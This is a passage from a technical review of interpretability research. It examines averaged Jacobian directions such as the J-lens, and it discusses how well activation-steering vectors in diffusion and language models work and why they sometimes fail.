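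Each of these directions came from a single image. To find global ones, the researchers compared the main directions of 100 images at the noisiest step. A strong direction in one image always had a close match in another, so they averaged the matching directions. The averaged directions produced the same change in different images, such as rotating a head or making a dog furrier. The researchers showed this with example pictures but gave no success rate.

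They also adjusted the average to each image, first projecting it onto the main directions at that image and then using the image's own Jacobian to turn the result into a change in the noisy picture. The images therefore share a direction in the deep layer, but the vector that edits the picture varies from image to image.

The method works less well at later generation steps. Near the start, about 25 directions account for most of the Jacobian's strength, but later it takes up to about 100. Park, Kwon and colleagues found it difficult to define global directions at these later steps. Their follow-up, *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023), found that the tangent spaces of different images become less similar as generation proceeds. This is probably because early directions change coarse properties that all faces share, while late ones change details specific to a particular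 face, such as wrinkles. In Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text prompts, each prompt had its own global directions.

A direction found from a single example can sometimes transfer to others without averaging. In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) took directions from the Jacobian at one face and applied them unchanged to other faces. A direction that closed the eyes or raised the eyebrows in one picture had much the same effect in others. They also ran principal component analysis on many faces, which found directions for pose, gender and age but missed the one for closing the eyes, so pooling examples can miss a direction that transfers well. These results may not carry over to language models, because face datasets are usually aligned so that the eyes are in about the same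 place in every picture, and prompts that differ in grammar, topic and length have no such alignment.

### One direction for every word

For language models, the best-known average is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). It averages whole Jacobians instead of their singular vectors. This avoids a nuisance, since singular vectors have no fixed sign and v from one context could cancel −v from another. The construction has three steps:

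1. Run the model on many ordinary passages. At each token, compute the Jacobian from the activation at a chosen layer to the last layer's activations at that token and later ones.
2. Average these matrices over positions and passages to get a single matrix J̄.
3. For each word w in the vocabulary, take its unembedding vector u, which the model multiplies with the last activation to score the word, and compute v = J̄ᵀu.

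The result is one direction per word at the chosen layer. A researcher can read an activation by projecting it onto these directions and listing the words with the highest scores, or steer the model by adding one of the directions to the activation. *U-Space* (2026) justifies averaging on the grounds that a Jacobian from one prompt mixes general structure with the particular context, while the average reflects a general disposition to output the word. On the mixed view, averaging keeps the part of a word's gradient that all contexts share and removes the context-specific residuals, provided they cancel.

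Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, show that v, the direction of the average local gradient, raises the word's score more on average than any other direction does, for small pushes of a given length. If the local gradient in context c is g_c, a small push δ raises the score by g_c·δ, and the mean of these gains is (mean of g_c)·δ. This holds even when the contexts disagree, so a push along v can lower the score in some of them. For example, if the gradient is (4, 0) in half of the contexts and (−2, 0) in the rest, the average is (1, 0), and pushing along it makes the word less likely in half of the contexts.

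Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues applied the lens to Claude models. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as a set of linear directions that behave somewhat like working memory. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues call it a workspace, after a theory of consciousness. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that they place it between 38 and 92 per cent of the way through the layers. They tested the lens on finding words that a model needs but has not written, such as the middle fact in a two-step question or the rhyme at the end of a couplet. Finding such words with one fixed matrix is evidence that some directions can be read in many contexts. However, the directions accounted for only a small part of the variation in activations, so most of the variation could still be local.

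### What an average removes

Averaging can also remove a direction that matters in every context. Suppose the Jacobian is diag(3, 1) in half of all contexts and diag(−3, 1) in the rest. The first axis always has three times as large an effect as the second, but its effects have opposite signs in the two halves, so they cancel and the mean is diag(0, 1).

Ostrow and colleagues turn this into a general formula. For a direction v of length 1,

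‖J̄v‖ = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c.

Here a is the average size of the change that v causes in the last layer. The factor ρ_τ is the share of this change that remains after averaging over later token positions, and ρ_c is the share of that remainder left after averaging over contexts. In the example, which has a single later position, the first axis scores 3 × 1 × 0 = 0 and the second scores 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If the responses in 1,000 contexts each have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, their average has a length of about 0.03.

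The circle of weekdays is a more natural case. If later layers compute the angle, the Jacobian at each day is the tangent there, and the seven tangents sum to zero. The average therefore contains no direction for "later in the week", even if the model uses one at every day. A score for "Monday" that depends only on the projection onto (1, 0) has the same Jacobian everywhere, so averaging leaves it unchanged. An instruction can also cause cancellation. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", which requires the model to process many features differently.

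The lens selects for directions that have the same effect across contexts. It can supply candidates for global directions, but it can't show that most concepts have one. The formula returns a vector for every word, so getting one doesn't show that the word's local directions agree across contexts.

To test whether the selection works in practice, Ostrow and colleagues measured the three factors in four open models, using text that was not used to compute the average. They tested the singular vectors of J̄, because every word's direction is a weighted sum of them. These vectors were more consistent across contexts than random directions, and their consistency fell steadily from the strongest to the weakest. It fell much faster in Qwen3-14B than in the smaller models. They take this to mean that consistent directions are concentrated in fewer dimensions in larger models, but this is a guess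 based on one model. The individual Jacobians also had quite different singular values from their mean, so J̄ does not describe what the network does at a typical prompt.

### Steering 19 models towards single words

Murphy and Brostow ran the broadest test of whether the averaged directions work for steering. In November 2026 they reported results for 19 language models from five families, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. For each model they computed J̄ from 128-token Wikipedia passages. They then steered towards each of 300 words in 16 other passages by adding the word's vector at almost every token, at a layer about halfway through the model. They scaled the vector to the length of a typical activation at that layer.

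In 18 of the 19 models, the intended word was the most probable of 1,500 candidates for 92 to 100 per cent of the words tested. The exception was Qwen3-8B, at 52 per cent, but steering it at a layer 73 per cent of the way through the model raised this to 98.7 per cent.

The side effects were also fairly predictable. If the vectors for "dog" and "puppy" point in similar directions, a push towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". Across all the other candidates, the predicted and actual changes had an average rank correlation of 0.70, compared with at most 0.04 after the words were shuffled. This is surprising because the prediction comes from averaging estimates for small pushes, and the actual push was very large.

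The result is compatible with Shafran and Geva's finding that locally best directions transfer poorly. They compared a direction with the best one available in each context, and an averaged vector can fall well short of that best direction but still make its word rank first if the push is large enough. Murphy and Brostow's figure is a share of words, so it doesn't show how much the effect varied among the 16 passages.

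### From words to concepts

Making "elephant" the most likely next word after any passage is a narrow success, because the model may write the word where it makes no sense, and the test did not evaluate the resulting text. Words also differ from concepts. "Bank" has one vector for both rivers and money, so the average blends whatever the two senses require, and honesty can appear in a text that never contains the word. Murphy and Brostow used only words of at least four letters that form a single token in every model family tested, which leaves out many names and all phrases.

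A sum of several word vectors may come closer to a concept. Yoo and colleagues used the lens to approximate a direction as a sum of a few word vectors with positive weights, in order to find out what that direction makes the model more likely to say.

An experiment with pictures gives better evidence that the vectors represent more than a word. Murphy and Brostow subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in several language models, including the text-only Llama-3.1-8B. They rotated the difference into the activation space of Qwen3-VL-2B, a model that answers questions about images, using a rotation fitted on other words. When they added the result to the activations for a photo of a dog, the model identified the animal as an elephant. Across 24 such pairs and four source models, it named the new object 87 per cent of the time.

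They then asked ten questions that did not name the object, such as whether it has wheels or can fly. When the two objects called for different answers, the steered model gave the new object's answer 74 per cent of the time. Without steering, it did so 6 per cent of the time, or 17 to 21 per cent when the new word was written in the prompt. The vector therefore changed the object's associated properties as well as its name.

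Even so, the effect depended on the picture. The same difference vectors produced the new object's name in only 38 per cent of photos of unrelated objects and 26 per cent of plain grey images. Presumably, subtracting "dog" helps only when the picture contains a dog. The difference between two global word vectors is therefore not necessarily a global direction for replacing one object with another.

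### One averaged matrix against many local ones

Mackey and colleagues compared the averaged Jacobian with the exact local Jacobian at each prompt, using the test sets of Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues. For each item, they recorded the best rank an expected word reached in any tested layer, with 1 being the best possible. The table gives the median rank, first for the averaged Jacobian and then for the local one.

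| What the test looks for | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle fact of a two-step question | 5 / 45 | 15 / 74 | 16 / 18 |
| Intermediate result in arithmetic | 35 / 1 | 7 / 1 | 7 / 3 |
| Language and concepts in multilingual text | 6 / 53 | 9 / 89 | 3 / 23 |
| Correct form of a misspelled word | 65.5 / 194.5 | 14.5 / 353 | 2 / 98.5 |
| Rhyme in a couplet | 1.5 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
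| Unstated association, such as an emotion | 2,658 / 2,502.5 | 1,461.5 / 2,247.5 | 114.5 / 980.5 |

The averaged Jacobian was clearly better for two-step facts in two of the models, and for multilingual text and misspellings in all three. The local Jacobian may give a word a low score because the word plays little part in what comes next at this prompt, while the average includes contexts in which the model would say it. The local Jacobian predicted the model's actual output more closely in all three models.

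Arithmetic is the exception. The local Jacobian ranked the intermediate result first in two models and third in the other, and averaging lowered its rank in all three. This would be expected if a number's effect depends on the calculation it appears in, though the arithmetic set is small.

The averaged Jacobian also had only a limited advantage over the logit lens, a much simpler tool that skips the Jacobian and applies the unembedding vectors directly to a middle layer. Across all test items, the logit lens had median ranks of 39 in Qwen, 10 in OLMo and 6 in LLaMA, compared with 24, 14 and 5 for the averaged Jacobian. For many of these words, the direction that works in the last layer already works reasonably well in a middle layer.

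### Separating straight parts from curved ones

Averaging keeps straight components and tends to lose curved ones, so it would help to know how much of an activation is straight. Mackey and colleagues measured this with their tangent-space test, which projects an activation onto its own tangent space. The projection should keep the straight components, and the part at right angles to the tangent space should contain the curved ones.

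To estimate the tangent space, they took each input token's 128 nearest neighbours in the model's vocabulary and found the directions in which these neighbours vary. They then mapped those directions to the layer being studied, using the Jacobian from the input to that layer. The estimated tangent space consists of the ways the activation would move if similar tokens replaced the ones in the prompt. They also tried estimating it more directly from neighbouring activations in the same layer, but this was much noisier in their small network for addition modulo 53 and list reconstruction.

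That network did the addition with two circles, which occupied four dimensions in total, and kept the lists in eight others. The projection separated the two almost perfectly: the tangent part preserved only the lists, while the perpendicular part kept addition intact and badly damaged the lists.

The network is a favourable case because its curves are nearly perfect circles around zero. If a circle were centred at (5, 0) instead, the tangent at the point (5, 1) would be (1, 0). Projecting the point onto that tangent would keep a length of 5 out of 5.1, so the curve would look almost straight there. In LLaMA, Mackey and colleagues measured from the average activation and from a fitted centre instead of zero, and both did slightly worse.

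They then read the tangent and perpendicular parts of real activations with the J-lens. The table gives the median rank of the expected word for the whole activation and for each part.

| What the test looks for | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle fact of a two-step question | 5 / 3 / 12,723 | 15 / 29 / 19 | 16 / 23 / 104 |
| Intermediate result in arithmetic | 35 / 6 / 12,942 | 7 / 26 / 3 | 7 / 17 / 16 |
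| Language and concepts in multilingual text | 6 / 5 / 704 | 9 / 7 / 48 | 3 / 3 / 41 |
| Correct form of a misspelled word | 65.5 / 30.5 / 3,923.5 | 14.5 / 9 / 165.5 | 2 / 1 / 539.5 |
| Rhyme in a couplet | 1.5 / 1.5 / 6,471 | 1 / 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 / 47 |
| Unstated association, such as an emotion | 2,658 / 776 / 20,893 | 1,461.5 / 945 / 2,931 | 114.5 / 71.5 / 923.5 |

In Qwen, the tangent part alone did at least as well as the whole activation on every test, and the perpendicular part was nearly useless. The same was true in four of the six tests in the other two models. This supports the linear view, since the tangent space has only about 3 to 17 per cent of the dimensions.

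Arithmetic again behaves differently in OLMo and LLaMA. In OLMo, the perpendicular part alone ranked the intermediate result third, better than the whole activation did. In LLaMA, both parts did worse than the whole, as if the model needed straight and curved components together. In Qwen, the tangent part was enough, which fits Hindupur and colleagues' finding that a closely related Qwen model compares numbers along straight directions. The projection also worsened results on two-step facts in OLMo and LLaMA, for unknown reasons.

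The J-lens favours the tangent part, because averaging has already removed directions whose effect changes along a curve. Mackey and colleagues' results with local Jacobians give an estimate of this bias. With the averaged Jacobian, the perpendicular part's average rank (lower is better) was 70 times the tangent part's in Qwen, 14 times in LLaMA and 3 times in OLMo. With the local Jacobian, the ratios dropped to 4.8, 1.6 and 1.5. The tangent part still did better, but much of its lead came from the averaging. The estimate of the tangent space may also be poor in OLMo, where it overlapped very little with the estimate from neighbouring activations.

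### Cancellation on the activation manifold

Given these results, Mackey and colleagues expected to improve the lens by restricting it to the manifold. They projected each local Jacobian onto the tangent space at its own activation and then averaged the projections. This made the lens much worse, raising the median rank over all items from 24 to 84 in Qwen, from 14 to 125 in OLMo and from 5 to 34 in LLaMA.

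The order of projecting and averaging matters. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle and the Jacobian is the identity everywhere. The average of the full Jacobians is then the identity. But each tangent projection keeps only one direction, and this direction turns as one moves around the circle, so the average of the projected Jacobians is half the identity. The average response is halved even though the later layers respond in the same way at every point.

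Mackey and colleagues measured cancellation with a ratio they call coherence, which is the squared size of the averaged matrix divided by the average squared size of the individual matrices. For diag(3, 1) and diag(−3, 1), it is 1/10. In Qwen, the coherence of the tangent part relative to the full Jacobian fell from 0.88 at layer 12 to 0.13 at layer 24. In LLaMA, it fell from 0.66 at layer 4 to 0.13 at layer 24. In OLMo, it fell less, from a peak of 0.77 to about 0.45.

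If the later layers responded identically everywhere and the tangent spaces were randomly oriented, the relative coherence would roughly equal the fraction of dimensions the tangent space occupies. At layer 24 that fraction is about 9 per cent in Qwen and 8 per cent in LLaMA, not far below the measured coherence of 13 per cent. So in these late layers, the directions in which one activation can move along the manifold seem to have little in common with those at another. Part of the cancellation may be sampling noise, since Qwen's tangent-only lens kept improving with more text.

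This result is compatible with Shafran and Geva's finding that the best directions for a concept agree more in later layers, although the two appear to conflict. Near the output, the full Jacobian approaches the identity, so a word's best direction approaches its fixed unembedding vector in every context. The manifold can still run in a different direction at each activation. An averaged direction can therefore have a consistent effect in late layers without following the manifold at most of the points where someone applies it.

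Much of the J-lens's signal comes from directions that lead away from the activations ordinary text produces, and the model's behaviour on ordinary text does not determine how it responds along those directions.

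## How text changes along a fixed direction, and what failures show

A steering vector's effect depends on both its direction and its strength α, which sets how far it moves the activation. As α rises from zero, the text usually shows no visible change at first, then a change in wording or style, then the intended behaviour, and finally repetition or nonsense. A researcher who tries only one strength may see any of these results, so one failed attempt is weak evidence about what the direction represents.

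### From no change to nonsense

At low steering strengths, probabilities can change a lot while the text looks the same. If steering raises a word's probability at each token from 0.01 to 0.1 per cent, the word becomes ten times as likely, but it still appears in only about one in ten responses of 100 tokens.

As steering gets stronger, the style of the text changes before the substance. When Jafari and colleagues steered answers to questions such as "How to Lose Weight?", the wording, tone, formatting and organisation changed, but the answers generally still served the question's purpose. Their method adapts the steering to each prompt, so answers steered with a fixed vector might stray further from the question.

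Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, steered Gemma-2B-IT and Llama2-7B-Chat towards 100 concepts. A judge model labelled each response as normal, expressing the concept, or corrupted ("nonsense, heavy repetition, broken symbols"). As the steering strength increased, the share of responses expressing the concept generally rose and then fell, while the share of corrupted responses kept growing.

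The strength α means little unless we know which tokens the vector was added to. In Gemma, most responses began to break down at a strength of 5 when Gao and colleagues added the vector to every token of the prompt, but at 50 when they added it only to the last token. In Llama, the corresponding strengths were 5 and 80.

In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared the side effects of steering and prompting. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. Relevance to the question averaged 44.0 under steering, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two kinds of prompt. These averages cover all trials, so steering at a well-chosen strength might do less damage. Steering matched or beat prompting for personality traits but did much worse at imitating public figures, which requires facts that steering along one direction probably can't supply.

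*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same problem in a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, whose text became less coherent as the strength of uniform steering increased.

### Why words rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, explain much of this sequence with a simplified model in which each concept is a set of words. When they steer it along a difference in means, the probability of a word z becomes proportional to

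p(z) · exp(αM(z)).

Here p(z) is the word's probability without steering, and M(z) is the word's average log-probability in contexts with the concept minus its average in contexts without it. Suppose M is 1 higher for "glad" than for "table", and 2 higher for "ecstatic" than for "table". The table gives the probabilities in per cent.

| Strength α | "ecstatic" | "glad" | "table" | Both joy words |
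|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 89 | 11 |
| 1 | 6 | 22 | 72 | 28 |
| 2 | 25 | 34 | 41 | 59 |
| 3 | 58 | 29 | 13 | 87 |
| 5 | 93 | 6 | 0.4 | 99.6 |

As α increases, a word becomes more likely only while its M exceeds the average M of the words the model is likely to write. That average also rises with α, so eventually every word becomes less likely except the one with the highest M. The probability of "glad" therefore rises and then falls, even though "glad" is a joy word, while the total probability of joy words follows an S-shaped curve.

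Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in eleven real models. At a strength of 200, the most probable next words for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter", and those for evil included "horrifying" and "murderous". The share of responses expressing the concept also mostly followed an S-shaped curve, except where punctuation marks became the most probable tokens. Gao and colleagues saw this share fall at high strengths, probably in part because their judge put broken text in a separate category even if it repeated a word for the concept.

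In the simplified model, steering raises the average prediction loss by an amount proportional to α² when α is small. Weak steering therefore barely raises the loss, but doubling its strength quadruples the increase. On a million tokens of web text, the loss in real models also rose quadratically at low strengths, then levelled off at high ones.

The effect of adding αv levels off because each transformer block rescales its input to a standard size, so what the later blocks add stays bounded while αv keeps growing. In the limit, the output depends only on v. Any vector therefore has the same effect in every context if α is large enough, whether or not it represents a concept. Consistency across contexts is evidence for a global direction only at strengths where the prompt still affects the output.

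### Four explanations of a failure

Steering may fail on a prompt because the concept has only local directions, but there are three other common explanations. The table gives an observation that would distinguish each explanation from the others.

| Explanation | Observation that would single it out |
|---|---|
| The concept is local | A vector from plain requests fails on role-play at every strength, while one computed from role-play works there |
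| The direction was badly estimated | Vectors from different samples of the same kind of prompt disagree, or cleaner examples of that kind cure the failure |
| The step left the manifold | No strength along the straight line works, but moving the steered activation closer to real ones, with the same reading for the concept, does |
| The step was the wrong size | The same vector works on the same prompt at another strength |

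These explanations can overlap, since a longer step usually ends further from the manifold, but very small steps help to separate them. If a step has the reverse effect no matter how small it is, as Monday's tangent does at Thursday, neither its size nor its distance from the manifold can be the cause. It is harder to distinguish a direction that tracks an accidental correlation from a local concept, and CARE addresses this problem.

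### Prompts on which steering backfires

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to report how much the effect of steering varies from prompt to prompt. They tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them about a model's behaviour or personality. For each dataset, they computed a difference in means at the token that gives the answer, such as "A" or "B". They added this vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the answer showing the trait minus the logit of the other answer. The slope of this logit difference against strength, which they call steerability, is positive when the vector works as intended.

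The slopes varied widely in every dataset, and in several the slope was negative for almost half of the questions. Steps that were too short would still give small positive slopes, so step size alone does not explain the negative ones.

The answer format was part of the cause. Suppose each unit of steering raises the trait's answer by 1 but also raises whichever answer is labelled "A" by 1.5 relative to "B". The slope is then 2.5 when the trait's answer is "A" and −0.5 when it is "B". The average slope is 1, but steering moves the answers to half of the questions the wrong way. Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data to prevent this, but the slopes still depended on them. Steering towards corrigibility worked better when the corrigible answer was "B", while a dataset on self-awareness had the opposite bias. The labels explained much of the variation in some datasets,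 but left most of it unexplained in others.

They also tested whether the vectors still worked when the prompts included instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait. The slopes with and without these instructions had a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, so vectors that worked on the original questions usually worked on the new prompts too. This is better evidence for a global direction than success on the original questions alone, because any smooth function is close to linear in a small enough neighbourhood. The evidence is still limited because the answer format never changed.

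Transfer tended to be worse where the instructions had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more, but the relation was weak. If it holds generally, it is a problem for steering, because people mostly want to make models do things they would not otherwise do.

### What agreement among examples predicts

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun looked for properties of the training activations that distinguish the datasets where steering works. Braun used 36 datasets of the same kind and computed each vector in Llama 2 7B Chat from 250 pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without it. Two measures predicted larger effects and fewer reversals on 500 other questions:

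- *Agreement* is the average cosine between each pair's difference in activations and the steering vector.
- *Separation* is the distance between the two groups' average projections onto the steering direction, divided by the typical standard deviation within a group.

A vector can be well estimated even when agreement is low. Suppose each difference is a shared vector of length 1 plus unrelated noise of length 3. A single difference has a cosine of only 0.32 with the shared vector, but averaging 250 of them shrinks the noise to 0.19 and raises the cosine to 0.98. Braun's resampling suggests that most of the real vectors were similarly stable. In most datasets, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. However, the smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which inflates these cosines.

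More examples would therefore not have helped much, and changing the type of training prompt made little difference. Braun concludes that a single vector is too simple to represent many of these behaviours.

Braun found that a linear classifier could completely separate the two groups of activations, even for traits that were hard to steer. This is not evidence that the model represents those traits along the classifier's direction, because there were only 1,000 activations in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A linear classifier can nearly always separate its training examples under those conditions, even if their labels are random.

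Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ₊ + Tr Σ₋),

where μ is the difference in means, and the two traces are the total variances of the activations with and without the trait. Its correlation with steerability was 0.76 overall and still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets or between layers.

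Step size may account for some of this correlation. If the strength multiplies μ without rescaling it, as in the protocol of Tan and colleagues, a longer μ raises both the ratio and the slope. Braun also found larger activation differences in the datasets that steered well. But agreement, which does not depend on length, correlated with steerability at 0.63 to 0.82 in the six models, so step size cannot be the whole explanation.

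Bhattarai and Alhanai argue that the ratio predicts success because it reflects how closely μ matches the concept's true direction. They tested this on artificial activations, each the sum of one chosen direction and a random selection of others. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between μ and the chosen direction, and only −0.33 with the number of other active directions.

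These results fit the explanation that steering fails when the direction is badly estimated. However, the artificial data always had a single true direction, so the concept could not be local. In real activations, a local concept would also lower the ratio. In the earlier example, harmfulness shifts activations by (1, 2) in plain requests and (1, −2) in role-play. With equal numbers of each and a noise variance of 1 in each entry, the difference in means is (1, 0), which is the part the two shifts share. But the difference between the shifts adds 4 to the variance of the harmful group, so the ratio is 1/8, whereas it would be 1/4 if the shift were (1, 0) everywhere. A low ratio is therefore a useful warning that steering may fail, but it does not show whether the cause is a bad estimate or a local concept.

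### Turning an activation and lengthening it

Adding a vector at a fixed strength changes both the direction and the length of an activation, by amounts that vary from token to token. If the concept direction is (1, 0), adding it at strength 10 to the activation (0, 10) gives (10, 10), which is 41 per cent longer and has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept direction. Adding it at the same strength to (0, 40) gives (10, 40), which is only 3 per cent longer and has a cosine of 0.24.

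*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates changes in an activation's direction from changes in its length, using seven models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. Probes given only the direction detected truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity about as well as probes given the whole activation, while probes given only the length performed close to chance.

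They then steered by replacing each activation with

y = βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) u),

where r is the original length, s is the concept direction and u is the direction of the rest of the activation. The number γ sets the cosine with the concept, and β sets the new length as a multiple of the old one. With γ at 0.7, raising β from 1.0 to 1.2 reduced perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by a factor of about 1.8. The scores for the intended effect varied by only about 2.5 percentage points across the values of β they tried.

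Some incoherence at high strengths therefore comes from the length of the activations and is not evidence against the concept direction. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that steered activations should stay as close as possible to ordinary ones, because keeping their original length did more damage here than increasing it.

Extra length may help because a longer activation makes the later layers' additions smaller by comparison. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest instead that it leaves more room for information other than the concept. That seems less likely, because β scales the concept and everything else equally, and in most of these models each later block rescales its input anyway. Neither explanation has been tested directly. They steered at only one depth, three-quarters of the way through each model, and the best length may differ at other depths.

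### A separate axis for each prompt

The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis of Gao and colleagues explains how steering can fail on individual prompts even if every concept has a fixed direction. Like the linear view, it treats a representation as a sum of concept vectors, but it allows the vectors to overlap, as they must if there are more concepts than dimensions.

For a given prompt, the *axis* is the vector from the current activation to one that would produce a fluent response expressing a target concept. This vector is the sum of contributions from several concepts, and the parts of those contributions at right angles to the axis cancel. For example, an axis of (2, 0) could be the sum of (1, 1) from the target concept and (1, −1) from another concept.

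A steering vector computed from many prompts will usually point slightly off this axis. Suppose it is (2, 0.5). The extra 0.5 pushes towards the target concept if the target is (1, 1), but towards the other concept if the target is (1, −1), even though the axis and the steering vector are the same in both cases. Gao and colleagues prove that, with more concepts than dimensions, the axis and the steering vector are in general not enough to predict which case applies.

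In a real model, the parts at right angles to the axis spread over thousands of dimensions. Gao and colleagues summarise them with a *normal plane*, spanned by the target's own part and the main direction of the others. Some sectors of this plane help bring out the concept, while others delay or suppress it. The axis and the plane together form the cylinder, and both differ from prompt to prompt.

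To look for this structure, they optimised steering vectors of 20 different lengths for each prompt and found the directions in which these vectors varied. Three directions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance, and the first alone for 79 per cent. But every vector started as a multiple of the same difference vector, so one would expect the procedure to produce one dominant direction. The sectors are better evidence, because moving around the plane at a fixed distance changed the loss in a regular pattern, and the favourable sectors stayed in much the same place as the push along the axis grew.

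They also gradually removed the part of ordinary steering vectors that is at right angles to each prompt's axis. The concept then appeared only at higher strengths, and the text stayed coherent for longer. They attribute this to the normal plane, but removing part of a vector also shortens it, which would by itself have both effects.

The hypothesis does not predict success on individual prompts. If the axis determined the outcome, prompts with similar axes should need similar strengths before the concept appears. The correlation between similarity in axis and similarity in required strength was −0.034, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gao and colleagues count this as support because, under their theory, the favourable sector can't be inferred from the axis. But a noisy measure of when the concept appears would also give a correlation near zero.

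Their theorem limits only predictions made from the axis and the steering vector. A Jacobian computed at the prompt adds information about how the model responds there, so the three-factor decomposition can predict the effect of a small push. If the hypothesis is right, varied results across prompts are not enough to show that a concept is local, because overlapping global directions would also produce them.

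### When success misleads

Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that several standard interventions, including adding a difference in means, move activations away from those that occur naturally. It divides the consequences into harmless and "pernicious" ones.

A departure is harmless to many claims if it has no effect on the later layers, as when it lies in their null space. But a departure that leaves the output unchanged may still alter an intermediate step, which would mislead someone studying that step.

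The pernicious kind activates parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary text. Grant and colleagues give an example with three units whose outputs add up to a score, where a positive score means class A and zero means class B. Each class has two natural activations, and the push is the mean activation of class A minus the mean activation of class B.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
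|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first example | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second example | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first example, after the push | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second example, after the push | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The push turns both B examples into A, but for the first it works only through unit 3, which no natural example of either class activates. Moving that steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations switches unit 3 off, and the score drops back to zero. Someone who looked only at the output would count two successes and might conclude that the network normally distinguishes the classes along this direction.

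Such a pathway can also cause a fault later, in a context nobody tested. Grant and colleagues extend the network with a third answer, C, which a signal from the context can trigger. After the push, the network answers the first B example with A when the signal is below 0.75 and with C when it is above. Without the push, no signal below 1 produces C. A test at low signal levels would therefore miss the fault.

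This example is artificial, and we do not know how often steering in language models works through idle pathways. Departures from natural activations are common and occur even when an intervention has the intended effect almost every time. Grant and colleagues reduced them in a 7-billion-parameter model, without losing accuracy, by training the intervention to produce activations closer to natural ones with the intended properties.

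They also used a small network trained on artificial data to test whether interventions transfer better when they depart less from natural activations. They fitted interventions on one group of classes and applied them to another. Interventions that departed further from natural activations on the first group were less accurate on the second, and the size of the departure explained 73 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

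## Tests that tell a local direction from a global concept

Researchers often interpret a direction by reading the texts that score highest along it. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that this can be misleading, using a BERT neuron whose apparent topic changed from one dataset to the next. Each neuron in their study was a single entry of BERT's final activation for a sentence, so it is a direction in activation space.

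The study used 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and novels. Annotators read sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one collection, and noted any pattern the sentences shared. Some sets contained the sentences that scored highest for a neuron or a random direction. Others contained random sentences, and the annotators did not know which sets these were. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions and 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. Across the four collections, a neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

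Nobody chose the random directions for their meaning, yet they looked as meaningful as the neurons. A clear theme among a direction's top examples is therefore very weak evidence that the direction represents a concept.

### Why one direction can seem to have several meanings

Besides global concepts, which become more common along a line from any starting point, the BERT paper distinguishes two narrower kinds:

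- A *dataset-level concept* has a direction, but the direction is meaningful only in the region where that dataset's sentences lie.
- A *local concept* has no direction at all. Sentences about mathematics, for example, may form a cluster without any line leading to steadily more of them.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how sentences cluster. Using only activations, a linear classifier could distinguish most of the collections, so they occupy different regions, and nearby sentences within a region tend to have similar meanings. Suppose questions about songs lie near (3, 5) and sentences about history near (3, −5). Both groups score about 3 along the direction (1, 0), although they are 10 units apart. The ten highest-scoring sentences in each collection come from one neighbourhood and share a topic, but the first coordinate need not represent either topic.

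Outliers made the problem worse, with the most distant 1 per cent of the Quora sentences filling 48 per cent of the top places, but the illusion persisted without them. Along the directions that carried over between collections, the words that most often became steadily more or less frequent were common ones such as "can", "is" and "she", so these directions may track grammar or style more than topics.

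Later work on larger models supports the geometric explanation. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found that activations in Qwen 2.5 7B also cluster by task, and that the difference between right and wrong answers is small compared with the difference between tasks. Neurons have turned out to be easier to interpret than the BERT study would suggest, since Tigges and colleagues could describe most of them by a single main role. However, those neurons are units inside a layer's MLP, and there is less reason to expect the entries of a final activation to line up with concepts. The warning against relying on one dataset still applies.

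### Evidence for a shared truth direction

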